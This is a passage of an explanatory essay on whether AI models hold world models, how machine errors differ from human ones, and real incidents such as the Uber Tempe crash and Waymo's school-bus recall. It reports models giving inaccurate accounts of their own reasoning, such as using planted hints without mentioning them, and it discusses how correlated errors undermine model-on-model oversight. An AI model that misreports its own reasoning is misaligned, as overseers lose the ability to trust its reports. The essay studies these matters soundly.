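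Van Duijn and colleagues attribute the difference to coverage. Random games reach all parts of the space of possible positions, while expert games stay in a small part of it. This is plausible, but the random collection was also nearly 180 times larger, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of coverage. Coverage also can't fully explain the taxi results, since random walks should cover a city well, yet the model trained on them scored only 50%. Language models in 2026 train on text that people chose to write, which is closer to championship games than to random ones. If coverage matters, their world models should be most reliable where people have described many unusual cases, and least reliable where people did not think such cases worth describing.

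### Orbits without gravity

A model can also make accurate predictions without finding the law behind them. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force,

F = G × M × m / r²,

where M and m are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. His laws apply to falling apples and tides as well as orbits.

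*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's law of gravitation. The researchers trained a model on simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position, which it did accurately even for systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of examples in which the right answer was the force on the planet. If the model had organised its knowledge of orbits around Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. But its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best fitted them made no physical sense. The formula also changed depending on which solar systems the researchers used.

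The general form of the test works for any domain with known states. In Othello, for example, a researcher can give every possible board a random label, 0 or 1, train the model on a few labelled games and see how it labels others. Two measures then describe how the model generalises:

- respecting state = P(same label, given the same board)
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label, given different boards)

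Both measures are necessary, because a model that labels everything 1 scores 1 on the first but 0 on the second. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello models tended to generalise according to which moves were legal next, treating different boards as the same if they allowed the same moves. This need not contradict the editing experiments, because the model's representation of the board can help determine its moves even if the model uses something easier for a new task.

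The orbit result shows that a model can predict accurately without having learned a general law, but it is weaker evidence of an alien mind than it may seem. The model was trained only on coordinates, and nothing in its training required it to represent forces. Newton could also draw on what he knew about pendulums, falling bodies and the moon. Most people who can catch a ball could not write down the law that governs its flight. The lack of a general law matters in practice when a model is applied to new problems. Vafa and colleagues report that models with better scores on their test also did better when trained on new tasks that depended on the same underlying states.

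Video generators raise the same issue, because realistic pictures are poor evidence of realistic physics. For the Physics-IQ test, Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 simple events, such as objects falling or colliding, and had models continue the films. A score of 100 meant that a continuation matched the real film as closely as a second take of the same event did. The best model in the original test scored 29.5. OpenAI's Sora scored 10.0, although its videos were among the hardest to tell from real ones. In April 2025 the developer of a newer model, MAGI-1, reported a score of about 56. Sora scored lower partly because it was given a single picture, while the highest-scoring versions of the other two models were given several frames, which showed how things were already moving. These scores are too old to rank the video models of 2026.

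### How a model adds two numbers

In arithmetic, researchers can examine which method a model used as well as whether its answer is right. Nikankin and colleagues (2025), cited by Van Duijn and colleagues, found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many small representations that each respond to a narrow numerical pattern, rather than with a single procedure.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Researchers at Anthropic traced which of the model's internal features influenced which others, then checked the most important links by suppressing features and watching the output change. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ended in 5. Together they gave 95.

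The method can be exact because any ten consecutive whole numbers include only one that ends in 5. An estimate that narrows the sum to, say, 88 to 97 leaves 95 as the only possibility. If the estimate is too vague, the answer will be off by ten. A child who forgets to carry the 1 is also off by ten and answers 85, so a wrong answer of 85 would not reveal which method produced it. Researchers had to look inside the model to find out. A collection of heuristics is a weakness only if it leaves gaps. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models did much worse at arithmetic in base 9, where the familiar patterns about final digits no longer hold. People who understand carrying can adapt it to base 9, though most would be slow and make mistakes.

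When the researchers asked the model how it had got its answer, its reply described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The model would have learned this explanation from the way people write about addition, but it doesn't match what the tracing found. Van Duijn and colleagues describe similar results for longer written reasoning. In one study, researchers planted hints about the answer in the question, and the models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of cases. A model's account of its method is therefore weak evidence about that method. The same is true of people, who in classic psychology experiments confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

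The same tracing study also found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhyme words became active at the end of the first line, before it began the second. When researchers suppressed the planned word or inserted a different one, the second line changed. So a system that produces one word at a time can still represent how a line will end before writing it. It is uncertain how far this extends to the larger models of 2026, because few people outside the companies that build them can repeat the experiment.

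### Potemkin understanding

A model may also define a concept correctly but fail to use it. Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it then completed a poem in that scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme.

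Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few questions are enough to test whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme can usually also recognise one, so a teacher need not test both. If models misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can answer the same few questions correctly without understanding the concept. The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked them to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by classifying examples, producing new ones or editing existing ones. The "Potemkin rate", a measure of how often the models failed at this, was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

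The researchers doubled the error rate for classifying so that guessing, which gets 50% of yes-or-no answers wrong, would score 1. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got about 27% of the classifications wrong, not 55%.

Failing to apply a concept counts as Potemkin understanding only if people who can define it would not fail in the same way, and measuring the failure rate of models alone can't establish that. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that many people know the rules of chess but find it hard to play out a few moves in their heads. Some failures may also come from the form of the task. For example, rhyme depends on sound, but language models process pieces of written words. The tests do show that a correct definition is poor evidence that a model can use a concept, but most of the seven models tested answered without first working through the problem in writing, so we can't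 infer from the results how often the newest models fail.

### Whether this counts as understanding

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) used a story to argue that a system trained only on text can learn the form of language but not its meaning. A highly intelligent octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands, learns the patterns in the islanders' messages, and starts impersonating one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help against an attacking bear, it can't give useful advice because it has no experience of anything the words refer to.

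Van Duijn and colleagues collect several replies. One is that a word's meaning may lie largely in its relations to other words, which text can teach. Few people have any direct experience of a quark, for example. Another is that people can refer to things they have never encountered because others in their community used the word before them. Models trained on that community's writing might be able to refer to those things in the same way. A third is to test whether models have the structure that experience is supposed to provide. In one experiment, researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a grid written out as text. It then used other direction words correctly, even when the researchers had rotated the grid, but not when they had scrambled which words went with which directions.

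The octopus also resembles the systems of 2026 less than it resembles those of 2020. Many models now process images, and an agent that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback on the word "delete". Van Duijn and colleagues note that this feedback mostly arrives as more text, and they know of no study of whether it changes what models represent.

Part of Bender and Koller's argument is therefore a testable prediction that a text-trained system will fail when a task depends on the world the words describe. The rest is a claim about what "meaning" is. If meaning by definition requires contact with the thing meant, no test result could show that a text-only model has it.

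Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, makes a stronger prediction in *LLMs are not like you and me—and never will be*. He argues that they never learn proper world models, and that this is why they make illegal moves in chess and overlook inflation when comparing prices. His other examples include a picture made with GPT-5 in which a Canadian prime minister died before he was born. This universal claim conflicts with Othello-GPT, which learned to make legal moves from lists of moves alone and had an internal board that researchers could read and alter. The taxi results fit well with a narrower claim that models trained on human text often lack a consistent picture of a domain and can't be relied on for unusual cases. Marcus's examples support the narrower claim only loosely, because several are errors in generated pictures, and a list of failures doesn't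 show how often a model succeeds.

The sociologist Harry Collins attributes the difference to how people come to know things. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) returns to a survey in which Collins sent physicists a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard way of detecting gravitational waves. The physicists chose to ignore it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal, and partly because it read like a typical "cranky" attack on relativity. Physicists learn this kind of judgment largely by talking with other experts. Much of that talk is never written down, so language models can't learn the judgment from text.

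Collins and Thorne apply the same idea to puzzles. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a deliberately silly version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors on a game show. About a year later, language models got it right. Collins and Thorne attribute this to online discussion of the puzzle, or to developers correcting the answer by hand, rather than to better reasoning. They wrote a new variant, which models answered very differently from people, and predicted that models would soon match people on that one too.

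If this explanation is right, models should improve only on questions that people have already discussed. The car wash results give mixed support for this. Many models still failed on close variants of the viral question, but the best came close to human scores on a set of newly written scenarios. A better test would be to give successive models unpublished variants. If newer models did better on these too, discussion of the particular puzzles could not explain the improvement.

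*More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026), by Collins, Thorne and two other colleagues, extends the argument by sorting the failures of language models into 13 kinds and tracing them all to the sources of the models' information. According to Cardiff Met's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), the paper argues that children acquire a "classroom sensibility", including knowing when evidence is sufficient and when to admit uncertainty, while language models have a "response imperative", a tendency to answer whether or not they have a reliable basis. The tendency is real, but a lack of socialisation may not be the best explanation for it. When researchers removed the pictures from medical questions, GPT-4o often refused to answer and GPT-5 usually guessed. Neither model was socialised as children are, so the difference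 more likely comes from training or instructions, which developers can change.

Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, reach a more favourable conclusion from similar premises. They accept that models lack common sense and any grounding in experience, and that this makes their reasoning brittle. But they define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information by one's own intellectual capacity, and argue that imitating the steps of human thought can be enough. Models that work through a problem in writing can test an approach, notice an error and try again, which a parrot can't do. Kempt and Lavie also cite an experiment in which meaningless filler worked as well as written steps. This supports their view that reasoning need not resemble human reasoning, but it also means the written steps may not be what produces the answer.

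Marcus thus agrees with Kempt and Lavie about much of what models do. They all expect a model to do impressive work and then get something obvious wrong. They disagree about whether to call the process "reasoning", and another experiment of the same kind would not settle that. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recommend keeping observed performance separate from claims about the capacities behind it, and judging each capacity on its own evidence. Mitchell and Krakauer similarly suggest that different problems may call for different kinds of understanding, in which case the question of whether a model understands has no single answer.

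Experiments can still test whether a particular model keeps track of a board after an unexpected move, uses the information that a probe finds, or can apply a definition it has just given. The answers have practical value. Someone who wants directions from a model needs to know whether they will still work when a street is closed, whatever she thinks "understand" means.

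## How machine errors differ from human errors, and why people mispredict them

Most people who use a learned system can't look inside it, but they can see its mistakes. Two students who each score 80% on an exam may have missed the same hard questions or different ones, and a teacher can find out by comparing their papers question by question. Researchers have compared people and machines in the same way, and their results test Schneier and Sanders's claim that machines make errors where people would not.

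### Counting shared errors

The usual measure is error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted from a statistic called Cohen's kappa. It measures how far two systems fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The first step is to count the items that both systems get right or both get wrong. The share of such items is the observed agreement. Two systems with accuracies p₁ and p₂ would agree on many items even if their errors had nothing to do with each other:

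expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa compares the agreement beyond this level with the most there could be:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two systems each label 80 of 100 pictures correctly. If their errors are independent, we expect both to be right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 4, so the expected agreement is 0.68. If they actually agree on 72 pictures, kappa is (0.72 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.125. Both are then wrong on 6 pictures instead of the expected 4. If they were wrong on the same 20 pictures, kappa would be 1, and if they were never wrong on the same picture, it would be −0.25.

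Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret kappa for systems with equal accuracy in terms of copying. A kappa of 0.125 is what we would see if the second system copied the first system's result, right or wrong, on one picture in eight and handled the rest independently.

Kappa ignores which wrong answer each system gives. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a lorry, the two count as agreeing. A high kappa also does not prove that two systems work the same way, since two sorting programs can produce the same list by different procedures. A low kappa is more informative, because systems that use the same method should tend to get the same items wrong.

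Unequal accuracies also limit kappa. If people get 75% of pictures right and a model gets 95%, the two can agree on at most 80% of pictures, even if people also miss every picture the model misses. Chance alone would produce 72.5% agreement, so kappa cannot exceed about 0.27. If the model makes no errors at all, kappa is 0.

### Networks that fail together

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 convolutional networks, partly on the cue-conflict images from the texture experiment, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. On those images, the average kappa between people was 0.331. Between people and ResNet-50 it was only 0.068, and between people and AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network, it was 0.080. CORnet-S, whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system, did no better, at 0.066.

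The networks were much more like each other. CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.711, and the highest value in the study, 0.793, came from two networks with different designs and very different numbers of layers. In all three experiments with altered pictures, networks agreed with each other more than people did.

D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of one network can still perform differently on stress tests. This is possible because networks that share most of their errors can differ on the rest.

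Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, suggest that networks share errors because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. If so, two copies of one network trained on different pictures should share fewer errors than two different networks trained on the same pictures, and they found evidence of this.

The same study tested whether newer models had become more like people. Ninety people classified images from 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy pictures, after seeing each image for a fifth of a second. The researchers gave the same images to 52 models. The best models matched or beat human accuracy on most of the sets, but a large gap in error consistency remained.

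More accurate models also made more human-like errors on five of the 17 image sets, including sketches and silhouettes, but not on the other 12. When classifying sketches, a few models trained on hundreds of millions of images shared more errors with people than with standard networks. One of these was CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because a model called Noisy Student learned from 300 million images and was more accurate than people overall, yet its errors were not very human-like.

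Part of this pattern may come from how kappa is calculated. On the five sets where models improved, people were more accurate than most models, so better models were also closer to people in accuracy. On the other 12, the better models were more accurate than people, which lowers the highest kappa they could reach.

Kappa is also a noisy measure. Klein and colleagues calculated margins of error for the 2021 data, which the original study had left out. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the models, but the margins were too wide to separate any model from its neighbours in the ranking. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per system and an accuracy of around 75%, which leaves enough errors to compare.

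### Showing the machine what people saw

Imagen, a picture generator that researchers had adapted to label images, was for a time the most human-like classifier, with a kappa of 0.31 with people. The researchers suggested that learning to generate pictures might have made its vision more human. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) found a simpler explanation in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*. Imagen shrinks every picture to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. When they shrank or blurred the test pictures for OpenCLIP, an ordinary classifier, it became more human-like than Imagen without retraining.

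| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| OpenCLIP, shrunken pictures | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred pictures | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Blurring closed 60% of the gap between OpenCLIP and people. Wolff and colleagues attribute this to human vision, which also loses fine detail in the eye and the first stages of visual processing, especially when a picture appears for only a fifth of a second. The blur that produced the most human-like errors was close to the one that best imitates this loss.

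Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level, which makes a high kappa easier to reach, but this probably accounts for little of the gain. With average accuracies of 0.78 and 0.72, kappa could still have been as high as 0.84, although the gap in accuracy may have been larger for some kinds of picture. Much of the apparent difference between how the model and people see therefore came from the model's sharper view of the picture. However, the blurred result applies only to brief glimpses. With more time, people make fewer errors, and many of the remaining errors come from lapses of attention, so there is less of a pattern for a model to match.

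The choice of pictures also affects how people and machines compare. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or blurred photographs until more than half of the participants could no longer recognise the object. At that point, a tiny further change lowered people's success rate by 0.71 on average, but the machines' rate by only 0.14. The researchers concluded that human vision depends on features that models don't use. But they had chosen the crops at the point where people fail. When other researchers chose crops at the point where a machine fails, the machine had the larger drop.

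In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models, including 23 closed commercial ones, and ten people on 80 black silhouettes. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also matched the level of consistency between people. The other 30 fell short, and half of them reached at most 78% of the human level.

A model that made no errors would score zero on Athreya and Malladi's measure of consistency with people, so the most accurate models have less room to look human. Their argument that consistency can vary freely at any level of accuracy is therefore only partly right. The order of the models is also uncertain because the test used only 80 pictures. But the four leading models were more accurate than people and still tended to fail on the same pictures, at least on silhouettes. Athreya and Malladi also tested how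 models group coloured marks and everyday objects, and a model whose choices were human-like in one test was often not especially human-like in another.

### Wrong answers to grid puzzles

Kappa depends only on whether an answer is wrong. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examines how answers go wrong, using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The most capable systems now solve nearly all of these puzzles, so the study used two weaker models that still make many errors, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B was run at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

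The researchers started from a short program that carries out the correct rule for a puzzle. A language model proposed changes to a few lines of it, and the researchers ran each altered program and kept those that reproduced a wrong answer a person or model had given. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which becomes red. The most common wrong answer made the rightmost shape red. An altered program that picks the rightmost shape instead of the odd one out gives the same answer, and it fits the puzzle's first two examples but not the third.

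Altered programs reproduced 49% of the human errors and 51% to 63% of each model's errors. The human and machine programs both tended to be simpler than the correct rule, and many fitted only some of the examples. The most common mistake for both was to tie the rule to the wrong feature, such as position instead of oddness. This mistake accounted for 45% of the human errors that programs could reproduce and 43% to 64% of the machine ones.

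LeGris and colleagues then trained classifiers to tell human from machine errors by the operations that the altered programs had added or dropped. They compared only errors on the same puzzle and scored the classifiers by AUC, the measure used for the pneumonia detectors, where 0.5 means guessing. Three kinds of classifier scored between 0.65 and 0.69, so the two sets of errors differ but overlap a great deal. For example, machine errors more often included extra arithmetic, while human errors more often left out a single drawing or colouring step.

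For GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort, where it was less accurate than people, the AUC was between 0.68 and 0.77. For Qwen3.5-27B and for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, both more accurate than people, it was between 0.57 and 0.63, which was not reliably better than guessing. Machine errors may become more like human errors as models improve, or a real difference may be harder to detect because better models leave fewer errors to learn from.

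People and models still tended to fail on different puzzles. The researchers ranked the puzzles by difficulty for people and for each model, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.30 to 0.34 between people and models, and 0.49 to 0.82 between models. However, three of the four "models" were GPT-OSS-120B at different settings, so some of the agreement between models comes from comparing one model with itself.

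How hard a puzzle is for people only weakly predicts how hard it is for models, which suggests that the gap between them is not purely one of degree. The similarity between their errors is also less complete than it seems, because the comparison leaves out about half of the errors, those that no small change to the correct rule could reproduce. Errors unlike any that people make would probably be among those left out.

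### Logic and ciphers

Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up human errors along with human knowledge. The argument "all roses need water, all flowers need water, so all roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. The mistake is easier to see if we replace "roses" with "cats". People reason more reliably when what they know about the world points to the logically correct answer, which psychologists call a content effect.

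In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues looked for the same effect by giving people and models three kinds of logic problem, including arguments like the one about roses and the Wason selection task. In the Wason task, the solver decides which cards to turn over to check a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other." Many people turn over an even number, which can't break the rule, and ignore an odd one, which can. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18. The language models showed many of the same patterns and, like people, answered more accurately when the content supported the logic.

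Other errors seem to come from next-token prediction, which should make a model do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text. McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) with a simple cipher. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words, even though decoding is mechanical and how ordinary the message sounds should make no difference.

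*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) connects this result with a Bayesian analysis, in which a system combines the evidence with its prior expectations. Suppose the coded letters favour the correct but odd word over an ordinary one by 10 to 1, but the ordinary word is 100 times more common in that position. A system that multiplies the two ratios together will favour the wrong word by 10 to 1. Weighing word frequency in this way is sensible when interpreting a smudged letter, but not when decoding a clean one.

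People also see what they expect to see, which is why proofreaders miss typing errors. But someone decoding a message with pencil and paper would go letter by letter, so an odd message would cause much less trouble. This may explain why language models can look both human and alien. Their errors resemble ours on tasks where people also rely on expectations, such as everyday logic, but not on tasks where people would switch to a procedure.

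Both sets of experiments used models that are long out of date. In 2024 McCoy and colleagues repeated the cipher tests with OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to work through problems in writing. It did much better than GPT-4 but was still more accurate when the answer was likely text. A 2026 model that can write and run a decoding program should depend even less on how likely the answer is, if it does so.

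### When models check other models

Shared errors make it less useful to check one model against another. If three models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the three are all right or all wrong together on 70% of questions and independent on the rest, the majority is wrong 7.8% of the time, so adding two models to the first removes less than a quarter of the errors. That overlap corresponds to a kappa of 0.7 between each pair, about the level that Geirhos and colleagues found between CORnet-S and ResNet-50.

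Goel and colleagues adapted the measure for language models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Their version also counts whether two models choose the same wrong answer. They report that errors become more similar as models become more capable, so adding better models to a panel may add less protection than one would expect from their individual scores. A person checking the answers may know less than the models but is more likely to make different mistakes.

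### Judging a model by one answer

People draw conclusions about a model's abilities from a few answers, even though the tests of Potemkin understanding suggested that a few answers can be weaker evidence of a model's abilities than of a person's.

For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected about 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people change their expectations about one question after seeing the answer to another. People generalised in consistent ways that a program could learn to predict, but the language models' results often did not follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models sometimes did worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

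Suppose 50 of 100 test questions look easy, and a careful user gives a model only those. Model A gets 90 of the 100 right, but all 10 of its errors are on questions that look easy. Model B gets only 70 right, but all its errors are on questions that look hard. The user will see Model A fail on 10 of her 50 questions and Model B on none, so Model B is more useful to her despite its lower test score.

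In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested several families of models on tasks such as addition, anagrams and geography, including questions that people consider easy. Bigger and more heavily trained models got more answers right, but there was no level of difficulty, however low, at which users could rely on them. These models also avoided fewer questions and more often gave wrong answers that sounded sensible. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the error rates are no guide to current systems. But the study still shows that a model's average score can rise while its answers need checking even on easy questions.

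Such misplaced trust can lead professionals to wrong answers. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, those with access finished 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work. The researchers also set a business problem that looked similar but that they had designed to be beyond GPT-4. Consultants had to combine figures from a spreadsheet with details from interviews, and those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

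The researchers chose this single task because the model failed at it, so the 19 points don't measure how much relying on AI usually hurts performance. A current model might well solve the problem. The experiment shows that skilled people, working in their own field, did not notice that they had moved from tasks the model could do to one it couldn't.

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, point out that researchers have made notable progress in building systems that predict where other systems will succeed. Machine errors therefore have a pattern that can be learned, even if it isn't the one people expect from dealing with other people.

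Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 for a web application in which users could practise three simple chess endings, each with a checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, with a board and draggable pieces, but usually included impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn to move although Black was already in check. A novice programmer might have struggled to make the pieces draggable, but would have checked that the puzzles worked. Mineault and colleagues call the failure alien because the models programmed skilfully but neglected the application's purpose. They expected later models to avoid this particular fault.

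### Why long tasks go wrong

The chess application also illustrates how one unnoticed error can spoil the rest of a long task. If a model has the same chance p of getting each step right and can't repair a mistake, it will complete a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99, it completes 10 steps 90% of the time but 100 steps only 37% of the time.

The research organisation METR measures task length by how long a task takes a skilled person. A model's 50% length is the length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% length is the shorter one at which it succeeds four times out of five. The ratio of the two lengths depends on how failures build up. With a constant failure rate r, the chance of getting through a task of length t is e^(−rt). The chance is 0.8 when t = −ln 0.8 / r, and 0.5 when t = −ln 0.5 / r. Dividing one by the other removes r:

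80% length / 50% length = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32

The philosopher Toby Ord noted that models' results on coding tasks were consistent with a constant failure rate. Mineault and colleagues calculated the ratio for leading models and found that it was about 0.3 for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, as expected if the failure rate is constant. It was about 0.2 for models from GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos. For people, they use a figure of 0.04 from earlier research.

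A lower ratio means that the success rate falls off more slowly on long tasks. How much more slowly depends on the exact curve, but a standard one for failure times, the Weibull curve, gives these results:

| Ratio | Success at a tenth of the 50% length | At the 50% length | At ten times the 50% length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 (constant failure rate) | 93% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 (models since GPT-4) | 87% | 50% | 3% |
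| 0.04 (people) | 73% | 50% | 21% |

Compared with a model that has the same 50% length, people do better on long tasks but fail more often on short ones. A low ratio therefore does not mean greater reliability in general.

Between GPT-4 and Mythos, the 50% length rose 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, while the ratio hardly changed. Mineault and colleagues conclude that newer models make fewer errors per step but have not become better at recovering from them. People can recover by noticing that an approach isn't working, learning during the task, or putting a problem aside and coming back to it. Mineault and colleagues think that the longer training after next-token prediction, which began with GPT-4, taught models part of this skill, and they propose training on records of human thought processes to teach the rest.

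The figures support this explanation less firmly than the calculation might suggest. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest point is at the limit of what they can measure. The human figure is also hard to compare with the others, because people may fail a short task when they are bored, tired or new to the subject, which has little to do with how errors build up.

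Differences between people can also lower the ratio by themselves. Suppose half of a group are novices with a 50% length of 1 hour, half are experts with a 50% length of 100 hours, and nobody ever recovers from an error. Each member has a ratio of 0.32, but the group's 80% length is about 0.7 hours and its 50% length about 4.9 hours, so its ratio is 0.15. The group's success rate falls slowly once most of the novices have failed, because most of the experts are still working. The same can happen with a single model that is good at some kinds of task and bad at others. To show that people recover from errors better than models do, researchers would have to give both the same long tasks, introduce a mistake partway through, and count how often each finds it.

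## Failures of context in real use

When a system fails in use rather than on a test with known answers, someone has to work out afterwards what it received and what it inferred. Public records rarely contain enough information to do this. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out that reporting to incident databases is voluntary and that the databases usually leave out sensitive material such as a model's written reasoning. The paper sorts the causes of an agent's failure into system factors (training and design), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the available information) and cognitive errors (faults in how the agent observes, interprets, decides or acts). In the three cases below, investigators or developers have published enough to trace at least some of these causes.

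### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the car's decisions from its logs in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar detected her.

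| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere and along the next lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
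| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It predicted each object's path from the object's past positions and the typical goal for its class, but it discarded the past positions whenever the class changed. Vehicles and bicycles had the goal of travelling along their lane. Unknown objects had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crossing had no set goal either. To predict from the woman's movement that she would cross, the software would have had to keep classifying her as a pedestrian.

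A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before the impact would have given the car enough time to stop. The software could slow the car by at most 7 metres per second each second, and its limit on sudden braking meant it took 1.4 seconds to reach that rate. At the speed it was travelling, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds without braking. But the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited another second before braking, because Uber had built in a delay to avoid braking hard for false alarms. By then it could not prevent a crash within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently.

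A person can expect something moving steadily across a road to keep going without knowing what it is. A police officer driving the car in a test at the site, under the same lighting, could see a stand-in for the woman from 637 feet (194 metres) away. Uber also knew that people cross roads away from crossings. It used motorised dummies to train its safety drivers to watch for them, and the drivers told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians.

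The crash shows what can happen when a system lacks ordinary knowledge about people, but it is weaker evidence about training. The list of goals and the discarding of past positions were part of Uber's design, and the NTSB does not describe them as rules the software learned from data.

The NTSB also named a human failure as the probable cause. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was looking down towards her phone from 6 seconds before the impact until about 1 second before. Her streaming account was playing a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety culture and the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs as further factors. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulations run by Volvo, the car's maker. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's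 past positions and to allow for people crossing anywhere.

### Robotaxis and school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too soon. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

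The software already had a feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A release in August 2025 changed how it predicted other road users' intentions. With this release, when a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could infer that the car might be blocking the bus and drive it on to clear the way.

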